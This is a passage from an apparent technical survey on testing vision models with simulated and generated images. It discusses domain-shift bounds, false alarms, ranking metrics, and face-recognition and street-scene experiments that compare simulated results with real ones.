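If the distance were tailored further, to a single model, the only set that would matter is the set of images that the model gets wrong. Calculating the distance would then require the probability that a real image belongs to that set, which is the real error rate that the tester is trying to measure.

A simulated test can be good even when the bound is empty. Suppose an otherwise perfect simulator puts a small watermark in the corner of every image, and the model ignores that corner. The model's results are the same on simulated and real images, but a program can use the watermark to tell them apart perfectly, so V is 1. The bound is empty because it has to hold for every model, even the worst one, which would use only the watermark.

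### From a simulated failure to a real one

The bound also limits only how high the real error rate can be. This is useful to a developer who trains a model on simulated data and hopes that it will work in reality, but it does not help a tester show that the real error rate is high. If the simulated error rate is 40%, the bound gives an upper limit of 40% or more, which is consistent with a real error rate of zero.

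What the tester needs is a lower limit. Fortunately, the proof still works if the real and simulated distributions change places, which gives

R_p(f) ≥ R_q(f) − V.

If the simulated error rate is 30%, the real rate lies between 20% and 40% when V = 0.1, and between 0% and 80% when V = 0.5. When the images are easy to tell apart, the lower limit is therefore as uninformative as the upper one.

Even a very small V would not guarantee that any particular simulated failure would also occur on real data, since both inequalities concern averages. Suppose V is 0.01, a closer match than a renderer is likely to achieve, and the model fails on 1% of simulated images. The real error rate could still be zero, in which case every simulated failure is a false alarm. A worst-case search worsens this problem because it reports individual cases and may find them in a tiny part of the simulated distribution.

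Ruiz and colleagues quote the bound from Ben-David and colleagues but say it does not suit their purpose, because their model is fixed and already trained on real data, and they want to draw conclusions about individual examples. They add that their task can have more than two categories, but this matters less because the version of the bound with V is not limited to two.

### Matching simulated and real cases

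Ruiz and colleagues therefore rely on the case-by-case condition given earlier, which requires the losses L_s and L_r on a simulated case and its real match to differ by less than ε with probability above θ. They define a match by assuming a function τ that assigns a real condition τ(ρ) to every simulator setting ρ. The images do not have to be similar, so the simulator with the watermark would meet the condition.

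The condition requires every simulator setting to have a real counterpart. A face model can combine a very long nose with a rare jaw shape, and there may be no real person to compare the resulting face with. Real data can neither confirm nor refute a failure on such a face.

It also requires τ(ρ) to describe the real case in enough detail. If a tester matches only the known factors, such as camera position, the unknown ones will vary from case to case. Suppose a model fails on 30% of real faces at a certain angle, and a perfect simulator reproduces this exactly. A simulated face and a real one drawn independently at that angle will both succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They agree only 58% of the time, so even a perfect simulator would violate the condition with θ = 0.9. When some factors remain unmatched, it makes more sense to compare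 average losses at each setting:

| E[L_s given ρ] − E[L_r given τ(ρ)] | < ε.

Domain shift also affects where to set the threshold for a failure. The search by Ruiz and colleagues stops as soon as a loss exceeds a threshold T, so many of the failures it finds may be only just above T. If the real loss can differ from the simulated loss by as much as ε, only a simulated loss of at least T + ε implies a real failure. The search could continue until it reached this higher value, but that would take more computation.

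Finally, the condition has to hold at the settings the search finds. Even if it holds at 95% of all settings, a search for high losses may spend much of its time in the other 5%. This makes the condition a very strong assumption for a worst-case search over many parameters.

Ruiz and colleagues consider checking the condition the most challenging part of this kind of research. Shape and texture take so many numbers to describe that it is almost impossible to find a real face close to a given simulated one. For their own check, they chose head angle because a program can measure it in photographs and it means the same thing in simulated and real images. They also write that earlier research neglected the problem, which is a little unfair to Alcorn and colleagues, who had compared renderings with 150 misclassified photographs.

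Pairs of real and generated images are easier to build by starting from the real ones. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021) did this for a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or car. Each of the 500 test photographs came with a mask showing the correct category of every pixel. The researchers gave the masks to a video generator, which drew a new street scene from each one. Each photograph and its generated counterpart shared the same mask, so the researchers could directly compare the network's errors on the two.

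To create new tests, they took masks from CARLA, a driving simulator, and turned them into images with the same generator. Simulated masks should differ less from real masks than rendered images differ from photographs. If the network behaves similarly on the matched pairs, testers have some reason to trust the new scenes too.

The agreement must also hold for simulated masks, not just real ones. The network was scored on how well its predicted regions overlapped the correct ones, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.196 on the scenes from CARLA, about 0.07 lower than on the generated counterparts of the photographs. Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest that the scenes may contain things that are difficult for the network. The lower score could also come from the generator, which was trained on real street scenes and may have drawn the simulator's masks less well.

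### False alarms and misses

A simulated test can produce false alarms or miss real failures. When real failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the genuine findings, even if the false alarm rate is low.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 matched cases, a model fails on 2% in reality. The simulator reproduces 80% of these failures, but the model also fails in simulation on 10% of the cases it handles correctly in reality.

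| | Simulated failure | Simulated success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Real success | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 simulated failures are real, or about 14%. In general, if r is the real failure rate, s the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, and a the share of sound cases that fail in simulation, then

share of simulated failures that are real = s × r / ( s × r + a × (1 − r) ).

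Reproducing all of the real failures (s = 100%) would raise the share only to about 17%. To reach 50% with the original s, the tester would have to reduce a from 10% to about 1.6%.

Overall agreement is a poor measure here of how well the simulator reveals real failures. The simulated and real results agree in 898 of the 1,000 cases, but a simulator on which the model never failed would agree in 980 and reveal none of the 20 real failures.

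The test in the example is still useful. A developer who checked the 114 simulated failures with real data would find 16 genuine ones, whereas finding 16 among random cases would take about 800 checks. A simulated success is also reassuring, because only 4 of the 886 fail on real data, a rate of 0.45% compared with 2% across all cases. Reporting all 114 simulated failures as weaknesses without checking them would be a mistake.

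The same simulator looks much better when the model often fails. If half of the real cases are failures, 89% of the simulated failures are real. So the results of a check on one set of cases may not apply to another. In the studio test by Leclerc and colleagues, for example, a smaller share of the simulated failures would probably have been real for a model that rarely failed there.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes running a self-driving car through scenarios in a simulator and then repeating some of them on a test track. Two of the repeated tests had failed in simulation. In eight track runs of these two tests, the car violated the safety requirement five times, including one collision, so the other three runs were false alarms. The car also violated the requirement once in a test rated as marginally safe in simulation, but never in the tests rated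 as safe. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of predicted failures that also occur on the track is about 31% to 86%, and even this is too narrow if runs of the same test tend to have similar results.

The track results also varied from run to run. In one test, the smallest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres. In another, the car came within 1.94 metres on its first run, although the simulator had predicted 5.85 metres. Because of this variation, a single real run cannot establish that a simulated failure was a false alarm, so the tester has to repeat the real test and compare failure rates.

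### Subtracting a baseline

Testers often account for the look of the renderings by measuring the drop in accuracy from an easy rendering instead of from photographs, as in the example of the rotated bowl.

Suppose a classifier has the following accuracies, and nobody has photographs taken in fog:

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | Unknown |
| Renderings | 75% | 50% |

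Accuracy on renderings falls by 25 points in fog, which predicts an accuracy of 65% on real photographs in fog.

This prediction assumes that the renderings cost the classifier the same 15 points in fog as in clear weather. Let G₀ be the gap between photographs and renderings in clear weather and G₁ the gap in fog. Then

simulated drop − real drop = G₁ − G₀.

The subtraction is exact if the two gaps are equal. If the program draws fog badly, the gap will be larger in fog. For example, real accuracy in fog might be 80%, so that G₁ is 30 points and the real drop is 10. The simulated drop then overstates the effect of fog by 15 points. The gap can also be smaller in fog, because fog may hide the unrealistic surfaces that confused the classifier in clear weather. If real accuracy in fog is 52%, G₁ is 2 points, and the real drop is 38 points, which is 13 more than the simulated drop.

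The prediction also depends on the scale used to measure the effect of fog, even when the simulator is equally good in both conditions. In the renderings, fog removes 25 points, which is a third of the correct answers. Subtracting 25 points from the 90% accuracy on photographs gives 65%, while reducing it by a third gives 60%. A third option is to use the odds, the ratio of correct to wrong answers. Fog divides the odds on renderings by three, from 3 to 1. Dividing the odds of 9 on photographs by three gives 3, or an accuracy of 75%. The predictions therefore range from 60% to 75%, and the simulated results alone cannot show which is best.

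Subtraction works worst when the baseline is very low or very high. In *3DB*, baseline accuracy on the bowl and the mug was so low that it had little room to fall. A very high baseline can also hide an effect. Leclerc and colleagues' network recognised 100% of the easy renderings of the baseball but only 66% of the photographs of baseballs. A moderate change in lighting may leave accuracy on the renderings at 100% but still cause errors on the photographs, many of which are already close to the limit of what the network can recognise.

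The baselines should also use comparable scenes, since a rendering on a white background is simpler than most photographs. Rendering the same scenes as the photographs would give a closer estimate of G₀.

### Useful tests with a remaining gap

Developers do not always need the exact error rate. Rosenzweig and colleagues point out that a test can be useful even if simulated and real results differ, and that closing the gap completely may be unnecessary in practice. In their experiment, a program could easily distinguish the network's outputs on real images from its outputs on generated ones, but the network's scores on the two still tended to rise and fall together for some categories, such as cars and people.

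A test that ranks models or conditions correctly can help developers choose a model or decide which condition to work on first. The ranking of models can change when synthetic images shift some scores more than others, as happened with the vehicle detectors on drone images. Two models stay in the right order if the gap between real and synthetic scores differs less from one model to the other than their real scores do. If model A is right on 90% of real images and model B on 86%, but renderings lower A's score by 15 points and B's by only 10, B scores 76% and A 75%.

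Simulated tests can also rank conditions in the wrong order. If darkness lowers a model's score on real images by 15 points and fog lowers it by 10, developers should work on darkness first. But if the simulator draws darkness well and fog badly, the simulated drops might be 12 and 25 points, and developers would start with fog. Testers can reduce this risk by photographing a few examples of the top-ranked conditions before spending money on them.

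Deciding whether a system is safe to use depends on its actual failure rate, not just a correct ranking. The best of five pedestrian detectors may still miss too many pedestrians, and fog may be the worst condition without being dangerous. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list the effect of simulation fidelity on safety claims as a fundamental open question for self-driving cars. They give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real results agree, and describe it as a first step towards statistically defensible claims.

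### Models that are easier to test

Researchers can avoid domain shift by testing models trained only on renderings. The missing viewpoints that Shu and colleagues' examiner found are good evidence that the search method works, but much weaker evidence about any system in use, because hardly anyone would deploy a classifier trained only on Blender renderings of ShapeNet objects.

Applying such results to a deployed model requires assuming that a network trained on photographs has similar weaknesses. This is plausible when the weakness comes from the task or the design of the network. For example, barrels and bowls look alike from below in both photographs and renderings. It is less plausible when the weakness comes from the training data, because the views missing from photographs differ from those that Shu and colleagues removed. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings still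 need testing in the real world.

Testing two models of the same design, one trained on photographs and one on renderings, would be more informative. If both fail on the same overturned buses, the unfamiliar look of the renderings is probably not the whole explanation, because the second model was trained on renderings. If only the model trained on photographs fails, the cause could be the look of the images or a lack of overturned buses in its training data. Photographs of a few real overturned buses might show which, but adding renderings of them to the second model's training set would not.

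## Face recognition networks tested on simulated faces

Ruiz and colleagues searched a face simulator for faces that a face recognition network fails to recognise from a second angle. Because these networks had learned only from photographs, the researchers also trained two networks with a known weakness and checked whether simulated faces revealed it.

### Face verification and FLAME

A face verification system decides whether two images show the same person. Its network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system then compares the two lists, e₁ and e₂, by their cosine similarity:

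s = (e₁ · e₂) / ( |e₁| |e₂| ).

The similarity s is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. The system accepts the pair if s is above a threshold T and rejects it otherwise. Rejecting two images of one person is a false non-match, and accepting images of two different people is a false match. Raising T makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

Ruiz and colleagues always rendered two images of the same simulated person, so their tests can show that a passport gate would turn away a passport's rightful owner, but not that it would let an impostor through.

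The faces come from FLAME, which describes a head as an average shape plus a weighted sum of standard changes:

head = average head + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …

The changes S₁, S₂ and so on come from the statistics of the scanned heads. The first two roughly control the height and width of the face. Other numbers turn the neck, open the jaw and move the eyes. FLAME covers only shape, so Ruiz and colleagues took the skin from a second statistical model, the Basel texture model.

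### A gap in the training photographs

To plant a weakness, Ruiz and colleagues trained face recognition networks on photographs from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 491,000. They trained one network on all the photographs, one on a set without faces turned far to one side (side A), and one on a set without faces turned far to the other (side B). They used a program called DECA to estimate how far each head was turned. The filtered sets still had about 440,000 and 449,000 photographs.

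Then they tested the three networks on 25 simulated people. Each pair of images showed one person from the front and with the head turned, at angles ranging from full profile on one side to full profile on the other. Plotting each pair's similarity against the angle gives one curve per network. The table shows the area between the normal network's curve and each weakened network's curve, so a larger number means a greater loss.

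| Faces missing from training | Turned far to side A | Nearer the front | Turned far to side B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Side B | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Each network lost the most similarity on the side left out of its training. The contrast with the front is stronger than it looks, because the middle column covers twice as wide a range of angles as each of the others. The network trained without side A also lost a fair amount on side B, where its similarity at full profile was 0.10 lower than the normal network's. A tester who did not know how it had been trained would correctly find side A weaker, but might suspect a problem with both sides.

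The experiment shows that simulated faces can reveal a weakness that came from real training photographs. The simulated faces looked enough like photographs for the results to show the effect of the poses that Ruiz and colleagues had left out of training. However, they measured all the curves on simulated faces and did not test the weakened networks on real faces turned to either side. The networks would very probably do worse on those faces too. Photographs held back from training could have confirmed this, since DECA had already estimated the angles.

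The weakness was also easy to find, because it affected about a tenth of the training photographs and the testers knew where to look. The result does not involve the search or show how often a simulated face reveals a weakness that real faces would not.

Ruiz and colleagues describe this as the first link between simulated failures of this kind and the real world. Adam Kortylewski, who also worked on that paper, had already done something similar with Egger and other colleagues in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017). They left ranges of head angles out of the training images and measured recognition on simulated faces at every angle. Networks trained only on faces within 45° of the front did much worse outside that range. Most of their networks were trained on simulated faces, but they report the same pattern for networks trained on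 real ones.

### Searching for people the network fails to match

In the main experiments, a program searched for simulated people whose two images the network would not match. It draws the simulator parameters ρ from a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 0.05 and uses the policy gradient to move the centre μ. For this distribution, the change in μ is proportional to

Σ (R_k − b) × (ρ_k − μ),

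where R_k and b are again the reward and the baseline, so the centre moves towards faces with above-average rewards.

The paper defines the reward as the negative of the loss. Maximising this reward would lead the search to faces that the network matches easily, so the reward has to rise with the loss. For two images of the same person, the loss should be high when the similarity is low, so the negative of the similarity would work as the reward.

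The first search varied 15 shape numbers and 15 texture numbers, each within two standard deviations of the average. Each simulated pair had one image of the face from the front and one in profile. The network, a ResNet-50 trained with a loss function called ArcFace, was right on 99.1% of pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photographs. It was right on 99% of 100 random simulated people, but its accuracy was 36% when the search chose the faces.

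The two high figures are less comparable than they seem, because half of the LFW pairs show two different people and none of the simulated pairs do. The 36% measures something else, the share of search runs that found no failure. Ruiz and colleagues ran the search 100 times, with up to 200 rounds each, and 64 runs found a failure.

Random sampling would also make the network look much worse if the program counted results this way. If the network fails on 1% of random faces, a set of 200 will include at least one failure 87% of the time, giving an "accuracy" of 13%. If it fails on 0.1%, the "accuracy" would be 82%. A single failure among 100 random faces is compatible with either rate, so the contrast between 99% and 36% does not show that the search is better than chance.

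The second set of searches, which is more informative, varied 62 numbers: 30 for shape, 30 for texture and two for the angle of the head, which could turn up to 90° sideways and tilt up to 22.5°. Ruiz and colleagues tested four networks, all of which scored about 99% on LFW. The two random methods drew 1,000 faces each. The other two methods were run 100 times each, and their columns again show the share of runs without a failure.

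| Network | Uniform random | Gaussian random | Random optimisation | Policy-gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ArcFace | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93% | 49% |
| ResNet-50, CosFace | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86% | 57% |
| SE-ResNet-50, ArcFace | 99.8% | 97.7% | 73% | 34% |
| MobileNet, ArcFace | 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 58% |

The policy-gradient search found a failure in 42 to 66 of its 100 runs, while random optimisation found one in 4 to 27. If both had the same number of rounds, this is good evidence that the policy gradient helps find failures.

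The paper's claim about efficiency is much weaker. For the first network in the table, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, and uniform sampling found one in 1,000. Ruiz and colleagues call this 400% more efficient, but about 4.1 failures per thousand against 1 is about four times as many, or 300% more. The comparison is also imprecise because uniform sampling found only one failure. The exact 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0.003% to 0.56%, so the true ratio could be anything from about 0.7 to 160. The algorithm may also draw several faces in each iteration, which would make its yield per face even lower.

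Gaussian sampling found about seven failures in 1,000 faces for the same network, a higher rate than the search. The comparison may be unfair to the search because extreme faces are harder to match, and the Gaussian distribution was so wide that about a third of the values would fall outside the allowed range unless the program cut them off. But the result suggests that much of the search's success could come from reaching extreme faces, which a simple method can also do.

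### What the failing faces looked like

The faces that the networks failed to match often had a long nose, a tucked-in jaw, very pale or dark skin, or differences between the left and right halves. FLAME's fourth shape number, for example, can pull in the jaw, a change that is hard to see from the front but obvious in profile. Both images show the same person, because the simulator used the same numbers for each, but the front view may not contain enough information for anyone to tell. People might also fail to match some of these pairs, but Ruiz and colleagues did not test this.

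The allowed range also includes very unusual heads. Each number stays within two standard deviations of the average, which is reasonable for one number, but the search can push many to the limit at once. If the 30 shape numbers follow independent bell curves, as models of this kind usually assume, the sum of their squares, measured in standard deviations, is about 30 for a typical person and above 51 for only one person in a hundred. For a head with every number at its limit, the sum is 120. A limit on the sum would have excluded such heads.

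Ruiz and colleagues report that most of their unsuccessful runs got stuck at the edges of the range, and that the problem is worse with many parameters. They also warn that FLAME may lack some of the variety of real faces, which could hide a network's bias against certain groups. The most serious limitation is that they could not find real people who resembled the failing faces, so nobody knows how many of these failures are false alarms.

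### Regions of failure

A failure matters more if similar faces fail too. Ruiz and colleagues therefore look for whole regions of failure, with a method like the fill tool in a drawing program:

1. Start from one failing face and lay a grid over the simulator parameters around it.
2. Put the neighbouring grid points on a list. With n parameters, each point has 2n neighbours, one step up and one step down in each parameter.
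3. Take a point from the list, render the pair and test the network.
4. If the network fails, add the point to the region and put its untested neighbours on the list.
5. Continue until the list is empty.

The resulting region can have any shape, but it includes only failures connected to the first one. A second region needs its own starting point, and a coarse grid can miss a narrow connection or jump over a gap. The number of tests grows with the volume of the region. A region ten steps wide in each parameter has about 100 points if it spans two parameters and 10⁶² if it spans all 62.

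Ruiz and colleagues demonstrated the method with two parameters, the first shape number and the first texture number. One image showed a neutral face from the front and the other a profile with an open jaw. Only the ResNet-50 trained with ArcFace failed in a region of the grid. The others matched every face, although all the networks had trained on the same photographs. MobileNet was the most robust, with similarities far above the threshold.

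They take this as evidence that failures are not isolated points. This is expected, because when a small change in the face changes the similarity only slightly, any failure clearly below the threshold has failing neighbours. The size of the regions matters more, and one region in two dimensions is little evidence of that. The lack of a region in this test also doesn't show that a network is safe, since the 62-parameter search found failures for MobileNet in 42 of 100 runs.

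In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) explored such regions in the interpretable parameters of a simulator before Ruiz and colleagues, who believe they were the first to do so. Hamdi and Ghanem tested object classifiers trained on photographs. They rendered 100 objects from different directions and mapped where each network recognised them. Some failures formed what they call traps, small regions surrounded by views that the network recognised with confidence.

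An earlier method starts from one view and enlarges a box around it for as long as the network's confidence inside stays high. The same procedure can find boxes where the network fails. On average, the box of reliable views covered 16.8% of the space for ResNet-50 but only 7.9% for Inception-v3, even though Inception-v3 was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs. A box cannot follow an irregular boundary as a fill can, and testing its corners takes 2ⁿ images for n parameters, which is impossible with 62. The fill method and its use on faces were new, but earlier work had already searched for regions.

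### Do both images show the same person?

FLAME keeps a person's shape and texture fixed by construction, but a learned image generator may also change the face when it changes age or hairstyle. If the edited picture shows someone else, a network is right to reject the pair. In *SREFI*, Banerjee, Bernhard and colleagues (2017) had both people and a network match synthetic faces, but later tests differ in how thoroughly they check identity.

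Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, relied on their own inspection. They used the generator StyleGAN to change the pose, age, gender, smile and glasses of generated faces. For each attribute i they chose a maximum change ε_i that seemed to preserve identity, and they limited the combined change δ by

Σ (δ_i / ε_i)² ≤ 1.

The limit applies to all changes to a face combined, so if adding glasses uses the whole allowance, the head cannot also be turned. The FLAME search had no joint limit of this kind.

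Each network had to pick the right person from 100,000 generated identities. After a gradient search on 5,000 of them, ArcFace still identified 84.9% correctly, and two versions of FaceNet, an older network, identified 76.9% and 71.0%. Adding or removing glasses was the most effective change for all three. Accuracy fell as the number of identities to choose from grew, from about 85% with 5,000 to about 70% with a million.

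The results depend heavily on the identity limits. When Pérez and colleagues allowed changes eight times as large, ArcFace's accuracy fell to 4.1%, but many of those pictures probably no longer showed the same person. The results also depend on the search method. Within the original limits, the first method found hundreds of failures for ArcFace, while a second, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, found only three.

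*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) used human ratings to label whether two generated faces showed the same person. The researchers generated 100 sets of six faces, with a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and varied the pose, lighting, expression and age to produce 48,000 pairs. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and used the average of the other five as the label, regardless of what the generator had been meant to produce.

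All three networks that Liang and colleagues tested made the fewest errors on white faces. When the pose varied, one did much worse on Black women than on the other groups. The human labels make it less likely that failed edits explain these differences. But people are usually better at telling apart faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their judges came from different parts of the world, though they found no differences in the judgements between groups. The generator could still bias the results, for example if it produced less varied faces for some groups, which would make false matches more common for those groups.

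### Glasses, beards and masks

*CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial systems as well as research networks. The version published in June 2026 has 11,821 pairs of generated faces from eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity. The faces in each pair differ in one of 20 attributes, such as sunglasses or a beard. Image models and language models checked that each edit had worked. The researchers did not use a face recognition network to check that both faces showed the same person, because it would have removed the pairs that such networks fail to match.

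They asked people about 1,583 pairs instead. For 95.0% of the pairs, most respondents thought both images showed the same person. The survey also included pairs that the automatic checks had rejected, so this figure does not describe the final dataset exactly. People agreed less about whether the edits were right. Among pairs that had passed the checks, at least one person's answers matched the automatic result in 84.1% of cases, but the majority's answers matched it in only 62.6%.

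Amazon's Rekognition failed to match 24% of East Asian men and 29% of East Asian women when one image had sunglasses, but no more than 4% in any other group. FaceNet failed on 31% to 80% of the pairs with a face mask, depending on the group. Wrong identities in about 5% of pairs could easily explain a failure rate of 2%, but not rates this high unless they were concentrated in these groups. Low failure rates are also uncertain because each combination of attribute and group has at most 75 pairs, and a system with no failures in 75 pairs could still have a true failure rate of up to 4.8%.

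The thresholds may also be unreliable. Ramesh and colleagues set them so that each system would accept 0.1% of pairs of different generated people. They used 12,000 pairs, so each threshold depended largely on the dozen most similar ones. Rekognition's threshold was 96.6 out of 100, compared with 65.0 when they allowed 1% false matches. If the generator made a few supposedly different people look almost alike, the stricter threshold is too high, and the system will seem to reject too many pairs of images of the same person.

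### Line-ups and whole test sets

Simulated faces can also be too easy. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) imitated a police line-up, in which a network has to match a photograph to one of six similar faces. FaceNet was right on 73.1% of line-ups with real faces and 75.5% with rendered ones, while ArcFace was right on 82.7% and 95.6%. A tester who used only the rendered faces would expect ArcFace to fail on about 4% of line-ups, but it failed on about 17% of those with real faces.

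Norman and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the blur, noise and compression of the rendered images until the network was as accurate on them as on real images. This correction requires results on real images, and it matches only overall accuracy, so the network may still fail on different kinds of face in the rendered images than in the real ones.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*. They ran 24 networks on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real ones and compared the rankings. The two best synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the real ones. SynMulti-PIE had a correlation of 0.03, so its ranking was useless, and ControlFace10k had −0.52, so it tended to rank worse networks higher. These last two datasets were designed for testing, whereas MorphFace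 and Vec2Face were built mainly for training.

The result for SynMulti-PIE contradicts *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2021), which introduced the dataset and found that it often gave error rates and rankings similar to those of real data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that the earlier evaluation covered only 64 identities. Their own result for Vec2Face may be slightly too favourable, because some of the 24 networks were trained on images from the same generator.

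Even the best synthetic sets poorly predicted how the networks would perform under strict security. Accuracy measured on these sets was within about 3 percentage points of accuracy on real data, on average. But when Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the threshold high enough to rule out every false match, the share of genuine pairs that a network rejected differed from the share on real data by an average of 24 points.

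## Measuring whether simulated results predict real ones

The best synthetic face datasets ranked recognition networks in nearly the right order but poorly predicted how many genuine pairs each network would reject under strict security settings. A simulator can therefore predict one kind of result well and another badly. Testers with both simulated and real results can compare them in four main ways, each of which misses something.

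### Four ways to compare results

The easiest method is to compare average scores. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians in real images and 79% in simulated ones, the averages almost match. But they could be this close even if the detector missed tall pedestrians in the real images and short ones in the simulated images, because the differences would cancel out.

Case-by-case correlation avoids this problem, but it requires pairs of matching cases. Let aᵢ be the model's score on real case i and bᵢ its score on the simulated counterpart. Pearson's correlation is

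r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² ),

where ā and b̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the pairs lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A simulator that lowers every score by 30 points still has a correlation of 1, so r says nothing about the level of the scores. It also depends on the choice of cases. If all the cases are about equally difficult, there is little variation to predict, and r may be close to zero even though every simulated score is nearly right.

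To compare rankings, testers need several models. Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's formula applied to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Robotics researchers often use the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) as well, which takes into account how much a wrong order matters. For K models with real success rates A₁ … A_K,

MMRV = (1/K) × Σ max over j of v(i, j),

where the sum runs over the models i, and v(i, j) is |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| if the simulator puts models i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. It is 0 for a perfect ranking. A correct ranking still leaves open whether the best model is good enough to use.

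The fourth comparison is of how often a model makes each kind of error, such as mistaking pavement for road, on real and simulated data. Two models with the same score may need different repairs, and one model may need different repairs for real data than for simulated data. For instance, the drone-image system Rex-Omni kept its rank on synthetic images, but its false detections rose fivefold. Even if each kind of error is equally common in real and simulated data, the errors may occur in different images.

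The following example has five models and two simulators.

| Model | Real accuracy | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| B | 88% | 65% | 70% |
| C | 75% | 50% | 81% |
| D | 60% | 45% | 72% |
| E | 40% | 20% | 68% |
| Average | 70.6% | 50.0% | 70.6% |

Simulator 1 underestimates the average by 20.6 points but ranks all five models correctly, so its rank correlation is 1 and its MMRV is 0. Simulator 2 gets the average exactly right but ranks the best model last. Its rank correlation is −0.3 and its MMRV is 0.346. A developer choosing a model should use Simulator 1. Adding 20.6 points to each of its scores would bring all five within 6 points of the real accuracies, but calculating that shift requires real results.

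The two measures of ranking can also disagree. The rank correlation would fall to 0.9 whether Simulator 1 swapped A with B or D with E. The MMRV would be 0.008 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, because a developer who confuses A with B loses 2 points of accuracy, and one who confuses D with E loses 20.

A correct ranking of a few models may also be luck. A random ranking has a 1 in 6 chance of being correct for three models and a 1 in 120 chance for five.

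### Street scenes with a generated twin

The street-scene experiment by Rosenzweig and colleagues used three of these comparisons. It tested only one network, HRNetV2, so there was no ranking of models to check. The network had learned 19 categories from street photographs in the Cityscapes dataset. Each test photograph was paired with a generated image that had the same mask of correct categories.

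The score for a category is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the prediction and the mask divided by the number in either. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80 / 120, or 0.67. The score for a whole image is the mean over the categories.

Rosenzweig and colleagues built two paired sets. Set A used the 500 detailed masks that came with the test photographs. The generator works well only with continuous video, and there were often gaps in time between these photographs. Set B therefore used 15,000 video frames, with masks produced by other networks. Its generated images were better, but its masks were less reliable.

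| Comparison of real and generated images | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 500 | 15,000 |
| Correlation of whole-image scores | 0.403 | 0.457 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other set explains. Here it is 16% for set A and 21% for set B, so the score on a generated scene is a rather weak predictor of the score on its photograph. For cars and people, the correlations were about 0.7, so the fit explains about half of the variation. Roads, buildings and vegetation also had fairly high correlations. The correlation for sky was low, probably because its scores hardly varied, although the network recognised sky well in both sources.

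Each photograph and its generated twin share a mask, so any feature of the layout that makes a scene difficult affects both. A distant car, for example, covers few pixels and is hard to outline in either image. Object size may therefore account for some of the correlation of 0.7. The correlation is still useful to a tester who wants to know which layouts are difficult, but it is weak evidence that the generator reproduces subtler causes of failure.

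One of the networks that made Set B's masks was a more elaborate version of the HRNet under test. If both networks make the same mistake on a photograph, the mask contains that mistake and the test marks the HRNet's answer as correct. The 15,000 frames are also far from independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene.

To compare the kinds of error, Rosenzweig and colleagues calculated what share of each category's pixels the network assigned to every other category. In set B, the shares were similar for photographs and generated images in large categories such as road, pavement, building, wall and sky. For example, the network mistook pavement for road or building in both. The similarity varied by category, and they conclude that errors do not always carry over between generated images and photographs.

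The program that could easily tell the two sources apart used only the network's output. For each connected region, it received 35 numbers, such as the region's size and the network's uncertainty inside it and along its edge. The program learned rules from 80% of the regions and applied them to the rest. Each of its best rules used a single threshold. In set A, most of the rules concerned the edges of regions, perhaps because the generator draws boundaries poorly.

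On average, the program was more accurate when it used only regions that the network had got completely wrong. This is worrying, because those are the results that testers most want to hold for photographs. The program was less accurate on set B, so better generated images did make the network behave more as it does on photographs.

### Moving the domain gap

The experiment's design is arguably more valuable than its correlations. Rosenzweig and colleagues split the step from a photograph to a simulated scene into two smaller ones:

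1. They keep the layout and change the source, by redrawing a real scene from its mask.
2. They keep the source and change the layout, by giving the same generator a mask from the driving simulator CARLA.

The domain gap between photographs and generated images now occurs in the first step, where the tester can measure it directly because every generated image has a real counterpart. The second step compares two sets of images from the same generator, so differences in style should matter much less. The remaining gap, between real and simulated masks, should be small because masks contain no textures, reflections or shadows.

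The design still assumes that the generator produces equally good images from simulated and real masks. One published image generated from a CARLA mask contains an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign.

The design also limits what a tester can vary. The researchers generated 100 CARLA sequences with random weather and lighting, but the masks record neither, so the generator determined the appearance. This method can test unusual arrangements of objects, but testing the network in fog or at night would need a generator with controls for weather and lighting.

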